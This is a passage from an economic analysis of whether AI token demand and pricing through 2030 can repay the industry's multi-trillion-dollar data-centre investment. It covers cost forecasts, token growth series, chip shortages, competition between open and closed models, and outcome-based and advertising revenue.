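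Assume also that each chip can do 10¹⁶ calculations a second and averages 30% of that over the year. Each chip would then process 30,000 tokens a second, and the world would need about 10.6 billion chips. If the model used all of its trillion parameters for every token, it would need 20 times as many chips.

Nvidia says a rack of 72 of its chips costs $5 million, or about $69,000 a chip. Sommer's $6.3 trillion would therefore buy at most 91 million chips, even if none of it went to buildings or power, and the world would need more than a hundred times as many.

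Under the same assumptions, about 116,000 chips, costing $8 billion, could serve all of today's requests. The four largest spenders invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone. Training takes up some of that capacity, but the comparison suggests that real chips process far fewer than 30,000 tokens a second. Memory limits their speed when they generate tokens, and they are often idle between requests.

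Caching and better technology could narrow the gap. In the hundred-step agent session described earlier, 98% of the input tokens were repeats. If the same were true of all 10 sextillion, caching would leave only a fiftieth of them to process from scratch, and the requirement would fall to about 210 million chips, a little over twice what the money could buy. A tenfold gain in tokens per dollar, in line with Gartner's forecast, would then be enough to close the gap. Without caching, the same gain would still leave a shortfall of about 12-fold.

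Ten sextillion tokens a year is therefore conceivable, but only if almost all of them are cached repeats or come from much smaller models than the one assumed here. The product mix would then be very different from today's, so the growth in token count would be a poor measure of how much more useful work AI was doing.

Nvidia also publishes a cost per token, which allows a check without assumptions about chip speed. It puts the cost of running GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, at 2 cents per million tokens on its B200 chip. At that rate, 10 sextillion tokens would cost $200 trillion a year, more than the world's annual economic output. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has an incentive to quote a low cost. But it also reports that better software alone had cut the cost to a fifth in two months, so a cost measured in 2026 may be a poor guide to 2030. A further fall of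 90% would bring it to $0.002 per million tokens, still ten times the implied price.

### Gartner's cost forecast

In March 2026, Gartner forecast that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. It also predicted that models in 2030 will be up to 100 times as cost-efficient as the earliest models of similar size, from 2022. Gartner expects the savings to come from better chips and data centres, improved model design, higher chip utilisation, chips designed only for inference, and running some jobs on phones and other local devices.

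A 90% fall over five years is 37% a year. Gartner modelled one set of scenarios in which providers use the newest chips and another in which they use a mix of available chips. Costs are considerably higher in the second set, which more closely reflects a company that has already filled its data centres with older chips.

Goldman expects a faster decline. Jim Schneider, who covers chip companies for the bank, said in May that chipmakers were reducing the cost of inference by 60 to 70% a year. At those rates, the cost would fall by a factor of 39 to 123 over four years.

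Neither forecast justifies an implied price of $0.0002, even if customers received the entire saving. Starting from 60 cents, a 90% price cut would raise the growth multiple to between 170 and 330. If Goldman's rates continued for four years and were passed on in full, the multiple would rise to between 650 and 4,100. The lowest figure combines the slower price fall with the high estimate of present use, and the highest combines the faster fall with the low estimate.

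### Who keeps the savings

Lower costs help to repay the investment if prices hold, but if competition forces prices down as well, providers have to sell more tokens. Suppose providers charge 60 cents per million tokens, spend 30 cents serving them, and need $1 trillion of gross profit a year to repay their investors. The 30-cent cost is illustrative. The table shows what happens if it then falls by 90%, to 3 cents.

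| Case | Price per million | Tokens needed a year | Customers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cost falls | $0.60 | 3.3 quintillion | $2 trillion |
| Price holds | $0.60 | 1.8 quintillion | $1.05 trillion |
| Price falls by the same 27 cents | $0.33 | 3.3 quintillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Price also falls by 90% | $0.06 | 33 quintillion | $2 trillion |

If the price stays the same, providers need only about half as many tokens as before, because almost all of the price is now profit. If they cut the price by as many cents as the cost fell, they need no more tokens than before, because profit stays at 30 cents per million tokens. They need more tokens only if the price falls by more cents than the cost does, which must happen if competition keeps the gross margin at the same percentage.

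In the last case, producing ten times as many tokens costs no more in total than before, but the difficulty is finding buyers for them. Customers would have to spend $2 trillion on tokens either way, and at 6 cents they would spend that much only if they had a use for ten times as many.

Sommer expects providers to keep part of the saving because many of the largest developers are losing money and need to cut their costs relative to revenue. "So the customer isn't going to see all of this money," he told CIO Dive in an interview about the March forecast. He expects small models (under 100 billion parameters) to become cheap enough for large technology companies to build into existing products, while the most capable models stay expensive. Schneider also expected margins to improve within 3 to 12 months of May because costs were falling faster than prices.

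*Token Deflation* (Tech Economics, 2026) argues, by contrast, that if the price of a token falls by 90% in a year, a provider has to sell ten times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, and more to grow. The newsletter compares this to a treadmill that sellers cannot leave, since revenue falls as soon as volume growth slows while prices are still dropping. The arithmetic is right, but the 90% fall is for a fixed level of performance. A provider whose customers move up to better models each year loses much less revenue per token.

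Price data since Schneider's interview suggest that customers are receiving much of the saving. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price businesses paid fell by 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents. That is a yearly rate of about 65%, in the middle of Goldman's range for the fall in costs. The comparison is loose, because some of the fall came from customers choosing cheaper models, which also cost less to run. The fall in prices is more worrying for owners of older chips, because Goldman's rate describes what chipmakers achieve with new equipment. A company that bought its chips two years ago has higher costs but has to accept the same market price.

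Providers also differ in how well they can hold prices. Roytburg reported in September that Anthropic's average price had stayed near 90 cents since June, almost double OpenAI's. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, took this as a sign that Anthropic had "some pricing power", but he saw it weakening as OpenAI gained a larger share of tokens by charging less.

The balance may also depend on when supply catches up with demand. While chips are scarce, providers have less reason to cut prices to fill their data centres. Schneider expected the shortage to last at least another year and thought chipmakers could catch up in about two, which would be 2028. Sommer's revenue requirement is highest at the end of the decade, when providers could also be under the most pressure to pass savings on to customers.

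## The case that demand is growing fast enough

Optimists about AI spending reply that token use is already growing several times faster than it would need to at constant prices. They add that chips are too scarce to meet demand and that agents have barely begun to spread.

The heads of AI and cloud companies tell investors much the same on earnings calls. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the company was still "supply constrained" and that cloud customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50% (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). In October he spoke of "huge demand" (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Pichai has an interest in describing demand as strong because Google sells cloud capacity, but the company's revenue figures support him. Google's cloud revenue grew by 63% in the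 year to the first quarter of 2026, 82% in the year to the second and 103% in the year to the third.

Figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggest how much further token use could grow. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion tokens a month. According to The American Bazaar, the record six and a half years earlier was 100,000, which Altman now considers roughly the average per person worldwide. If one person in a thousand worldwide used a hundredth as much as that employee, together they would need about 100 quadrillion tokens a year, close to Sommer's estimate for the whole world today.

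Software developers, the heaviest users so far, are also far from saturated. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, by the research group Epoch AI, starts from about 30 million developers worldwide, of whom 47% used AI daily in mid-2025. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If all 14 million daily users spent that much on 250 days a year, the total would be about $1 trillion a year, half of Sommer's $2 trillion. Actual use at Meta implies a much smaller total. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 700 million each, which would cost around $420 a month per employee at 60 cents per million tokens. At that rate, the 14 million developers would spend about $70 billion a year.

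### Forecasts that proved too low

Kindig (2026), in *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts*, lists forecasts of token use that proved too low. Dell, which makes servers for AI chips, once expected the world to use 1 quadrillion tokens a year by 2028. In October 2025 its chief operating officer, Jeffery Clarke, raised that to 57 quadrillion and added, "I'm sure we're wrong." Kindig puts use in July 2026 at an annual rate of 135 quadrillion. In 2023 the consulting firm Tirias Research forecast annual output of 20 trillion tokens by the end of 2024, and it now estimates that the true figure was 667 trillion. Its next forecast, 76.9 quadrillion for 2030, was out of date about a year later.

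Kindig, who runs an investment research firm that recommends AI stocks, suggests that Goldman Sachs' forecast may be too cautious because the bank estimated 5.6 quadrillion tokens a month in May, while she counts 11 quadrillion in July. This comparison is weak because use is unlikely to have doubled in two months. Most of the gap probably comes from different ways of counting.

Revenue is easier to check, and it has grown faster than forecast. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning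 $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd's median forecast for frontier AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he lists it as the one prediction on which he might have been overoptimistic. He also notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. The limited effect so far matters because Sommer thinks AI can earn the required revenue only by becoming part of transactions throughout the economy.

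Most of the forecasters missed the same development, the arrival of agents and reasoning models, so their errors are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen independent ones. People who expected slow growth were wrong about 2025 and 2026, but that is little help in predicting whether another surprise of that size is coming.

### How fast token use is growing

Google has published the longest series of token counts. It processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, 330 times as many. It also reports the tokens that customers buy through its APIs, which let other companies' software use its models. Google (2025) put that figure at 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) gives 10 billion and then 16 billion for the next two quarters, and Pichai gave 22 billion in July. By October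 it was nearly 32 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

OpenAI's API handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, twenty times as many as two years before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. The software vendor Panto puts the rate at 15 billion in the spring of 2026. *Today, the token economy is emerging* (Hale, 2026) reports a count of more than 140 trillion tokens a day in China, a thousandfold increase since 2024.

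The table shows each series converted to growth over one year. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, and Fireworks AI runs models for other businesses.

| Series | Period | Change | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 to May 2025 | 9.7 to 480 trillion a month | 49-fold |
| Google, all products | May 2025 to May 2026 | 480 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion a month | 6.7-fold |
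| Google, APIs | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 7 to nearly 32 billion a minute | 4.6-fold |
| OpenAI, API | October 2023 to October 2025 | 20-fold, to 6 billion a minute | 4.5-fold |
| OpenAI, API | October 2025 to May 2026 at the latest | 6 to 15 billion a minute | at least 4.8-fold |
| Microsoft | Q1 2024 to Q1 2025 | 5-fold, to over 100 trillion a quarter | 5-fold |
| Fireworks AI | October 2025 to July 2026 | 10 to 40 trillion a day | 6.3-fold |
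| OpenRouter | 20 months to late 2026 | 0.5 to 128 trillion a week | about 27-fold |
| China | 2024 to mid-2026 | 1,000-fold, to over 140 trillion a day | about 16-fold |

The Microsoft figures are a year older than Kindig's date of April 2026, since they match the ones Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave investors in April 2025. The Chinese growth rate assumes that the thousandfold rise took two and a half years, and it would be higher if the count ended before July.

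Token use at the large Western providers is growing roughly 4.5- to 7-fold a year, close to Sommer's estimate of six- or sevenfold for the world. OpenRouter is growing much faster, but its growth is a weaker indicator of total demand because some developers who join it were already buying tokens directly from providers. It handles 128 trillion tokens a week, or about 6.7 quadrillion a year, which is less than half the current rate of Google's APIs.

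Google's token growth has been uneven. In *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?* (2025), the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz noted that the company's monthly total rose by 250 trillion tokens a month between May and July 2025, but by only 107 trillion a month between July and October. He suggested that Google might have restricted free users to save money, run short of data centres, changed the balance between its own use and its customers', or found ways to do the same work with fewer tokens. A shortage of data centres would fit the optimists' case, but restrictions on unprofitable free users would count against it. Growth then picked up, and from October to May 2026 the total rose by about 270 trillion tokens a month. That was a growth rate of 14% a month, compared with more than 40% in the early summer of 2025.

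### What the counts include

There is no agreed figure for the whole world. Epoch AI cites the research firm Exponential View's estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 160 quadrillion a year, which is in the upper half of Sommer's range. The lower estimates are hard to reconcile with the companies' own counts. China's 140 trillion tokens a day and Google's 103 trillion should barely overlap, and together they come to 243 trillion. Goldman's estimate for May works out at about 180 trillion a day worldwide, and SGNL Intelligence's at no more than 50 trillion. Altman's world average also looks too low, since Google alone processed about 390,000 tokens per person in May. He may have been counting only OpenAI's tokens, or only output.

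Most of the tokens in Google's total earn no revenue directly. The total includes the AI summaries above search results, which users do not pay for, and Tunguz notes that it mixes internal and external use. If Google's APIs handled 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute in May, they accounted for 22 to 31% of the total. Advertising may pay for the summaries, but Alphabet does not report how much revenue they bring in or how much the Gemini app earns from its billion monthly users.

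The API counts are a much closer measure of sales. Pichai describes this use as paid, and nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July. At 60 cents per million tokens, a trillion would cost $600,000, so the first trillion from each of those customers would be worth about $300 million in total. But an API count includes cheap cached tokens and output tokens from frontier models at the same weight.

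Longer prompts and responses also raise token counts. Kindig cites a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in which reasoning models went from almost none of the traffic at the start of 2025 to around 60% near the end. The average prompt was four times as long as in early 2024, and the average response was three times as long. Token use could therefore have more than tripled without anyone making an extra request. Customers pay for hidden reasoning, so this growth produces revenue if prices hold, but it doesn't show that AI is doing more tasks.

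But the number of requests has also risen. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the Gemini app's users increased by 44% while their queries tripled, so queries per user roughly doubled.

Internal use also inflates some counts. The top token user among OpenAI's employees used 100 billion tokens in a month, which would cost $48,000 at the 48 cents per million that OpenAI earned from Ramp's customers in September, but no customer pays for them. Adding companies' figures together can also count the same request twice. A request sent through OpenRouter to a Google model can appear in both companies' counts, as can a request to an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts.

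Companies also choose which figures to publish. Google gave investors its total across all products in 2025, but Pichai's July 2026 remarks include only the API figure, and the latest total comes from the company's developer conference in May. Growth rates within one series are more reliable than any sum across series, provided the company has not changed what it counts.

### Signs of a shortage

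Rising rents for old chips are probably the best evidence that demand exceeds supply, because renters have to pay them. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that rents for AI chips at neoclouds rose by 48% over the past year, citing Silicon Data's figures on two older generations of Nvidia chips. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has been raising prices by 30 to 50% when leases come up for renewal.

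Cahn had expected older chips to lose value quickly, but chip rents have risen 48% over the past year. If they rose at that rate again, a chip that earned $100 in its first year would earn $148 in its second, compared with $70 if competition cut rents by 30%.

The rents are evidence of demand for chips, which is broader than demand for tokens. AI developers rent chips to train models as well as to serve customers, and they pay some of that rent with money raised from investors. More expensive memory and construction also push up rents. A lease signed in 2026 is weak evidence of rents in 2029, because several more years of construction will have added capacity by then.

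Epoch AI compares the growth of demand and supply. It modelled how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model with a trillion parameters, and checked the model against 111 real test runs. Estimated capacity at the end of 2025 ranged from 500 million output tokens a second for very long requests to 20 billion for short ones. For a model of fixed size, that capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI puts annual growth in demand at around tenfold, based on Google's and Exponential View's totals, though Google's May figures give only 6.7-fold. Demand is growing faster than capacity on either figure, and Epoch AI concludes that a "compute crunch" is near, especially for the long sessions that agents run, citing Anthropic's lower usage limits at peak hours as an early sign.

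The same figures suggest that serving customers was not using all of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Exponential View's total of about 5 billion tokens a second includes input. Epoch AI's short requests have eight input tokens for each output token. At that ratio, only about 560 million of the 5 billion would be output, and capacity would be about 36 times as large. If every request were of the longest kind, capacity would still be about 13 times as large as use. The chips counted in that capacity also provide only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Training, models larger than Kimi K2.6, and spare capacity for busy hours must account for some of the apparent slack. But if training accounts for much of it, part of today's shortage depends on how long investors keep funding training.

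### Whether present growth would be enough

At constant prices, token use has to grow 10- to 40-fold by 2030, or about 1.8- to 2.5-fold a year. Every series in the table shows faster growth than that. If use grew 4.6-fold a year, as it has on Google's APIs, it would rise 10-fold in 18 months and 40-fold in less than two and a half years.

Spending has also grown fast enough so far, even though prices have been falling. Tunguz reports that Ramp's customers used 85 times as many tokens in November 2026 as in January 2025 and spent 29 times as much. Those increases equal roughly 11-fold and sixfold growth a year. Ramp's figures exclude the large direct contracts and cloud sales that bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion would have to grow 20-fold to reach $2 trillion, or 2.1-fold a year for four years. Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold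 in the year to the first half of 2026.

The optimists are right about the present rate, but their case depends on it lasting, and small differences in how quickly it fades lead to very different totals. Google's all-product count doubled 5.6 times in the year to May 2025 and 2.7 times in the year to May 2026. If the number of doublings halved again in each of the next four years, use would rise only about sixfold by May 2030, short of even the 10-fold requirement. If the number fell by a quarter each year, use would rise 49-fold and pass the 40-fold requirement. Two years of data are not enough to show which path use will follow.

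The first year may have been exceptional, because Google was adding AI to products that already had billions of users, and it can do that only once for each product. After that, growth has to come from people using AI more, or from software that runs without people. The API series depends less on such launches and has not slowed in the same way. Its quarterly growth over the past year was 43%, 60%, 38% and about 40%. But four quarters is a short record, and even Goldman expects growth to slow. In the forecast that Kindig quotes, monthly use rises from 47 quadrillion tokens in 2028 to 120 quadrillion in 2030, growing about 1.6-fold a year.

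Growth in token use also depends on the spending it is supposed to repay. Part of the yearly increase in capacity comes from better chips, but much of it comes from buying more chips. The four largest companies spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. At that rate, their yearly spending would rise from about $730 billion to more than $8 trillion in four years, and $2 trillion of revenue would no longer come close to repaying it. If they stopped increasing their spending, the revenue they need would grow more slowly, but token use could keep growing at its present rate only if the efficiency of chips and models improved much faster.

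## The case that selling more tokens will not earn enough

Companies that sell tokens could make little profit even if token use grows as fast as the optimists expect. Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, set out this view in *Ways to think about token pricing* (July 2026). He thinks current conditions all point towards AI models becoming low-margin infrastructure, while other companies make most of the money from products built on top of them.

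### Near-equal models and a temporary shortage

Evans places the price of a token between the seller's cost and its value to the buyer. Competition pushes the price towards cost. Several companies make frontier models using mostly the same science and training data, and they get mostly the same results, so a customer can switch without losing much. AI models also have no known network effect like the one that made Windows more useful as more people adopted it, which supported Microsoft's high margins.

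Competition between near-equal products makes it especially hard to recover the fixed cost of training. A provider with spare chips gains from any sale priced above the cost of serving it, and if rivals bid the price down to that cost, no revenue is left to pay for training.

The chip shortage keeps prices from falling for now, but Evans expects it to end because more than a trillion dollars of new data centres is on the way and inference keeps getting more efficient. He attributes the shortage of early 2026 to a surge in demand from software development, a fairly small field. A new use that appealed to hundreds of millions of consumers would overwhelm capacity again, but he does not claim to know whether or when one will appear.

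Low margins alone would not stop investors from recovering their money. In a competitive industry, companies stop building when prices no longer cover the cost of new capacity plus a normal return, and Sommer's lowest threshold of 7% is a fairly normal return. Investors lose money if companies build too much before they stop. Evans's argument therefore counts more directly against the high valuations of model developers than against the repayment of the data centres.

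### Mobile data and fibre

Evans disagrees with the many people who compare AI data centres to the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid during the dotcom boom. His main objection is that most of the cost of fibre was digging trenches, which a company does once, whereas AI providers need more chips to serve more requests. He also argues that fibre construction ran far ahead of demand, while AI construction is far behind it.

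Mobile operators also have to buy more equipment as traffic grows. About 15 years ago a surge in use overwhelmed their networks, and they scrambled to add capacity and change their pricing. Mobile data traffic has risen by several orders of magnitude in 20 years, and the industry now has annual revenue of $1 trillion and capital expenditure of $200 billion. Yet operators' share prices have stayed flat, because companies selling products that run over the networks captured the value. Evans also likens tokens to megabytes because customers can't learn much from either unit about what they are getting for their money, so sellers need to offer bundles instead.

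Mobile operators take in five dollars of revenue for every dollar of capital expenditure. The four largest AI spenders plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026, while businesses worldwide spend $177 billion a year on using AI, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). The comparison leaves out consumer revenue and includes some spending unrelated to AI, but AI would need about $3.7 trillion a year in revenue to match the mobile industry's ratio.

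Evans warns that "analogies don't have predictive value". For example, many clever people in technology expected Android to beat the iPhone because Windows, the more open system, had beaten the Mac. He uses the example of mobile data only to show that an industry can be essential, sophisticated and expensive to build without being very profitable. He concludes that model developers will not gain lasting pricing power unless something changes that nobody can yet see.

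### Fixed budgets

Dubach makes a related argument about buyers. He imagines a bank whose head of operations has $2 million for AI contract review when the vendor cuts its token price tenfold. The bank can now review ten times as many contracts for the same $2 million, so the vendor sells ten times as many tokens but earns the same revenue. To spend more, the head of operations would have to persuade the chief financial officer to increase the budget for a product because its price had fallen.

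The vendor's revenue could even fall. Suppose the $2 million had paid for reviewing half of the bank's contracts. Reviewing all of them would have cost $4 million at the old price and costs $400,000 at the new one. Unless the bank finds another use for AI, the vendor loses 80% of its revenue.

Dubach also gives the counterargument that cheaper tokens change what people build. When a model call costs almost nothing, developers can design agents that make hundreds of calls per task, and demand may then rise faster than prices fall. He cites estimates of price elasticity just above one, which is close to the bank's case.

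Overall budgets have not been fixed. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on using AI rose 5.4-fold in a year, and that 55% of the increase came from new budgets rather than existing software or labour budgets. But this does not show that lower prices caused the rise, because AI also became more capable. Menlo dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which could carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The fixed-budget argument applies best to work that AI could already do. If that argument is right, revenue growth depends more on new capabilities than on cheaper tokens.

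### Cheap and expensive tokens

Dubach describes cheap and expensive tokens as almost two separate markets. Open-weight models supply much of the cheap market. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so any company with suitable chips can run the models and sell the output. Companies that host the same model have to compete largely on price.

Menlo's report compares these models with closed ones, which only the developer and its partners can run. It is based partly on a September survey of about 400 decision-makers at American businesses. The table combines figures from two Chinese news reports on Menlo's findings: 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026) and 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

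| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, September 2025 | 11% | 89% |
| Share of tokens, September 2026 | 19% | 81% |
| Share of spending, September 2025 | 6% | 94% |
| Share of spending, September 2026 | 4% | 96% |
| Growth in tokens over the year | 22.5-fold | 12.1-fold |
| Average price per million tokens, September 2026 | $0.13 | $0.70 |

The price of open-weight tokens fell by about 70% over the year, so sellers earned only about seven times as much revenue from 22.5 times as many tokens. The shares imply that closed models cost roughly 83 cents per million tokens a year earlier, so their price fell by only about a sixth.

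Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits if people believe that businesses will keep paying for frontier models. But the split is similar on OpenRouter, where Anthropic has about 12% of the tokens and roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). Its tokens therefore cost about seven times as much, on average, as those of all other models on the platform.

Measured adoption of open-weight models depends on whose customers are counted. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects developers to many models, rose from 11% in April to 62% on 22 August. Ramp's customers are more typical businesses, and Fortune (2026) reported that only 6.1% of those buying AI paid for platforms that serve open-weight models in July, up from 4.5% in January.

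If open-weight models supplied 62% of all tokens at Menlo's prices, the blended price would fall from 59 to 35 cents per million, and required token use would rise by about 70%. That would add little to the 10- to 40-fold growth already required. Frontier developers would lose more if they had to cut their own prices to keep customers, and OpenAI has already begun to do so. It cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to less than that of some Chinese open-weight models, according to Roytburg. Customers are also switching to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of Ramp customers' usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

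A company can sell many more tokens and still lose market share, as Google appears to have done. Tokens on its APIs grew 4.6-fold in a year, while Menlo estimates that its share of business spending on model APIs fell from 21% to 9%. If that spending grew 5.4-fold, in line with Menlo's total, Google's revenue from it rose only about 2.3-fold. The comparison is rough because Google's token count is worldwide and covers more than the business customers in Menlo's estimate.

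### How providers could keep prices high

Rising costs could reduce the number of competitors. Evans points to chipmaking, where the cost of a leading factory doubled every four years and the number of companies at the frontier fell from dozens to one, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If the same happens with frontier models, the two or three remaining companies could charge more. So far the field has not narrowed. Evans notes that Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies went from far behind to having competitive models in the six months before July.

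TSMC's margins are good, but its profit last year was $53 billion, less than half of Apple's. Investors in AI data centres would need $441 billion a year, more than eight times TSMC's profit, to earn a 7% return on Sommer's $6.3 trillion.

Governments could also limit competition. According to Evans, China is reportedly considering regulating open models, and some people close to President Trump have suggested the same. Chinese developers receive 89% of American businesses' spending on open-weight models, so restrictions could remove much of the cheapest competition, at least among new models.

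Another possibility is that models diverge, with each clearly the best in its own field. A hospital or a law firm would then have fewer suppliers to choose from, even if the number of frontier developers stayed the same. Anthropic's share of business API spending rose from 40% to 55% in a year, which suggests that customers see differences between models. But Google's fall shows how quickly a position can change, and Menlo partner Deedy Das said in comments on the report that frontier models are very hard to build but no company's lead is permanent.

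Many customers pay for the best model available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of business spending on using AI in 2026, up from 50% in 2025. But the premium for a new model fades. In Ramp's data, Anthropic's average price jumped when it launched Fable 5 in March, and OpenAI's jumped when it launched Sol in July, but both then fell back. Kharazian of Ramp told Roytburg that businesses will pay high prices but compare the expensive models with mid-tier ones that "are also really good".

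A provider therefore has to keep training new models to keep charging more. Evans puts the cost of training far above revenue. Menlo is more optimistic and estimates that businesses spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that goes into developing models. The three largest labs receive about $1.20 of that $1.70 and still have to pay for serving customers.

The best evidence against the mobile comparison is that AI developers already earn most of the revenue in coding, the largest market for AI applications, by selling their own products. Menlo estimates that revenue from their coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew to $10 billion.

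### Earning money without selling more tokens

Providers can also charge for something other than tokens. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has proposed that businesses judge AI by "useful intelligence per dollar" instead of cost per token, as Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reports. In September she said she would like business customers to pay only for completed work.

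Among these newer sources of OpenAI's revenue with published figures, advertising is the largest. ChatGPT chooses an ad to suit the current conversation and shows it separately from the answer. In most campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, so revenue does not depend directly on the length of the answer. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the business reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it.

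Sarah Friar said in early December that ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue had been $2 billion before the holidays and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The higher figure may be a seasonal peak, since Cyber Monday is a major day for online shopping. It is also only about 6% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue of $50 billion, which did not grow in October or November (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

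The Information reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $2.4 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and nearly $11 billion in 2027. If annualised advertising revenue rose steadily between the published figures and stays at $3 billion through December, the total for 2026 will be only about $0.9 billion.

Charging per completed task is most common in customer support, where buyer and seller can agree on what counts as success. According to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*, Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its AI agent resolves, and Zendesk charges about $1.20 to $1.50, but only if a language model confirms the result within 72 hours. OpenAI reportedly offers similar terms to a few of its largest customers, but it has not announced them or published prices.

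Under this arrangement the seller pays for failed attempts. At 60 cents per million tokens, Rolfes's 72,000-token office task costs 4.3 cents per attempt, or 6.5 cents per success if two attempts in three succeed. A seller charging 99 cents per success would have about 92 cents left for its other costs, and a fall in token prices would increase its profit instead of cutting its revenue. Competitors could still undercut its price per task.

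No one has published a total for revenue from charging by outcome, and the known examples are small. Sierra, which charges businesses for outcomes achieved by its AI agents, had annualised revenue of $150 million in February 2026, according to *The Outcome Tax* by thesythesis.ai. Sierra, Intercom and Zendesk all sell applications, so their success does not necessarily raise the profits of the companies that develop the models. Multi-step office work is harder to price by outcome, because buyer and seller may disagree about whether an agent has finished the job.

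The third approach, taking a share of transactions, has made the least progress. OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and charged Shopify merchants a 4% fee, according to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reports that only about a dozen of Shopify's millions of merchants were selling through it when OpenAI pulled back. Since March 2026 shoppers have had to pay in a retailer's app or on its website (Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026)). When they pay on the website, ChatGPT only refers customers to shops, as search engines do, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*. OpenAI has not published its revenue from checkout fees.

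Even if AI companies succeeded in charging fees on shopping, they would earn only a small share of the required revenue. Morgan Stanley projects that shopping through AI agents could be worth $190 billion to $385 billion in the United States by 2030, according to Hospitality Net's *OpenAI’s Commerce Repositioning*. A 4% fee on all of it would bring in $8 billion to $15 billion. To collect Sommer's $2 trillion a year at that rate, AI companies would have to charge the fee on $50 trillion of purchases a year.

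## How fast prices fall and whether spending rises as a result

Optimists and sceptics agree that tokens are getting cheaper, but disagree about whether customers will spend more in total as a result. The question is complicated because the price of a given level of performance falls several-fold a year while the cost of using the newest models rises.

### The price of a fixed test score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) calculated what it cost to run language models on three standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The tests were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software). For each test, they multiplied the number of tokens a model used, as published by Epoch AI, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices came from archived copies of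 the comparison site Artificial Analysis. Because the result is the cost of the whole test, a model with cheap tokens still counts as expensive if it needs a lot of them.

They fitted the same equation to each test:

log(cost) = a + b × score + c × time

The coefficient c measures how fast the cost changes among models with the same score. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since customers who shop around would choose from those.

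| Test | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| Software bugs | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Overall, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall 5- to 10-fold each year, or by 80 to 90%. The result for software development, where businesses spend most, comes from only 13 observations and is compatible with no fall at all.

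Costs fell fastest for the models with the highest science scores, dropping 31-fold a year, or halving about every ten weeks. For models with the lowest scores, they fell only 1.7-fold a year. A provider that reaches a new level of performance may therefore have only a few months to charge a premium for it.

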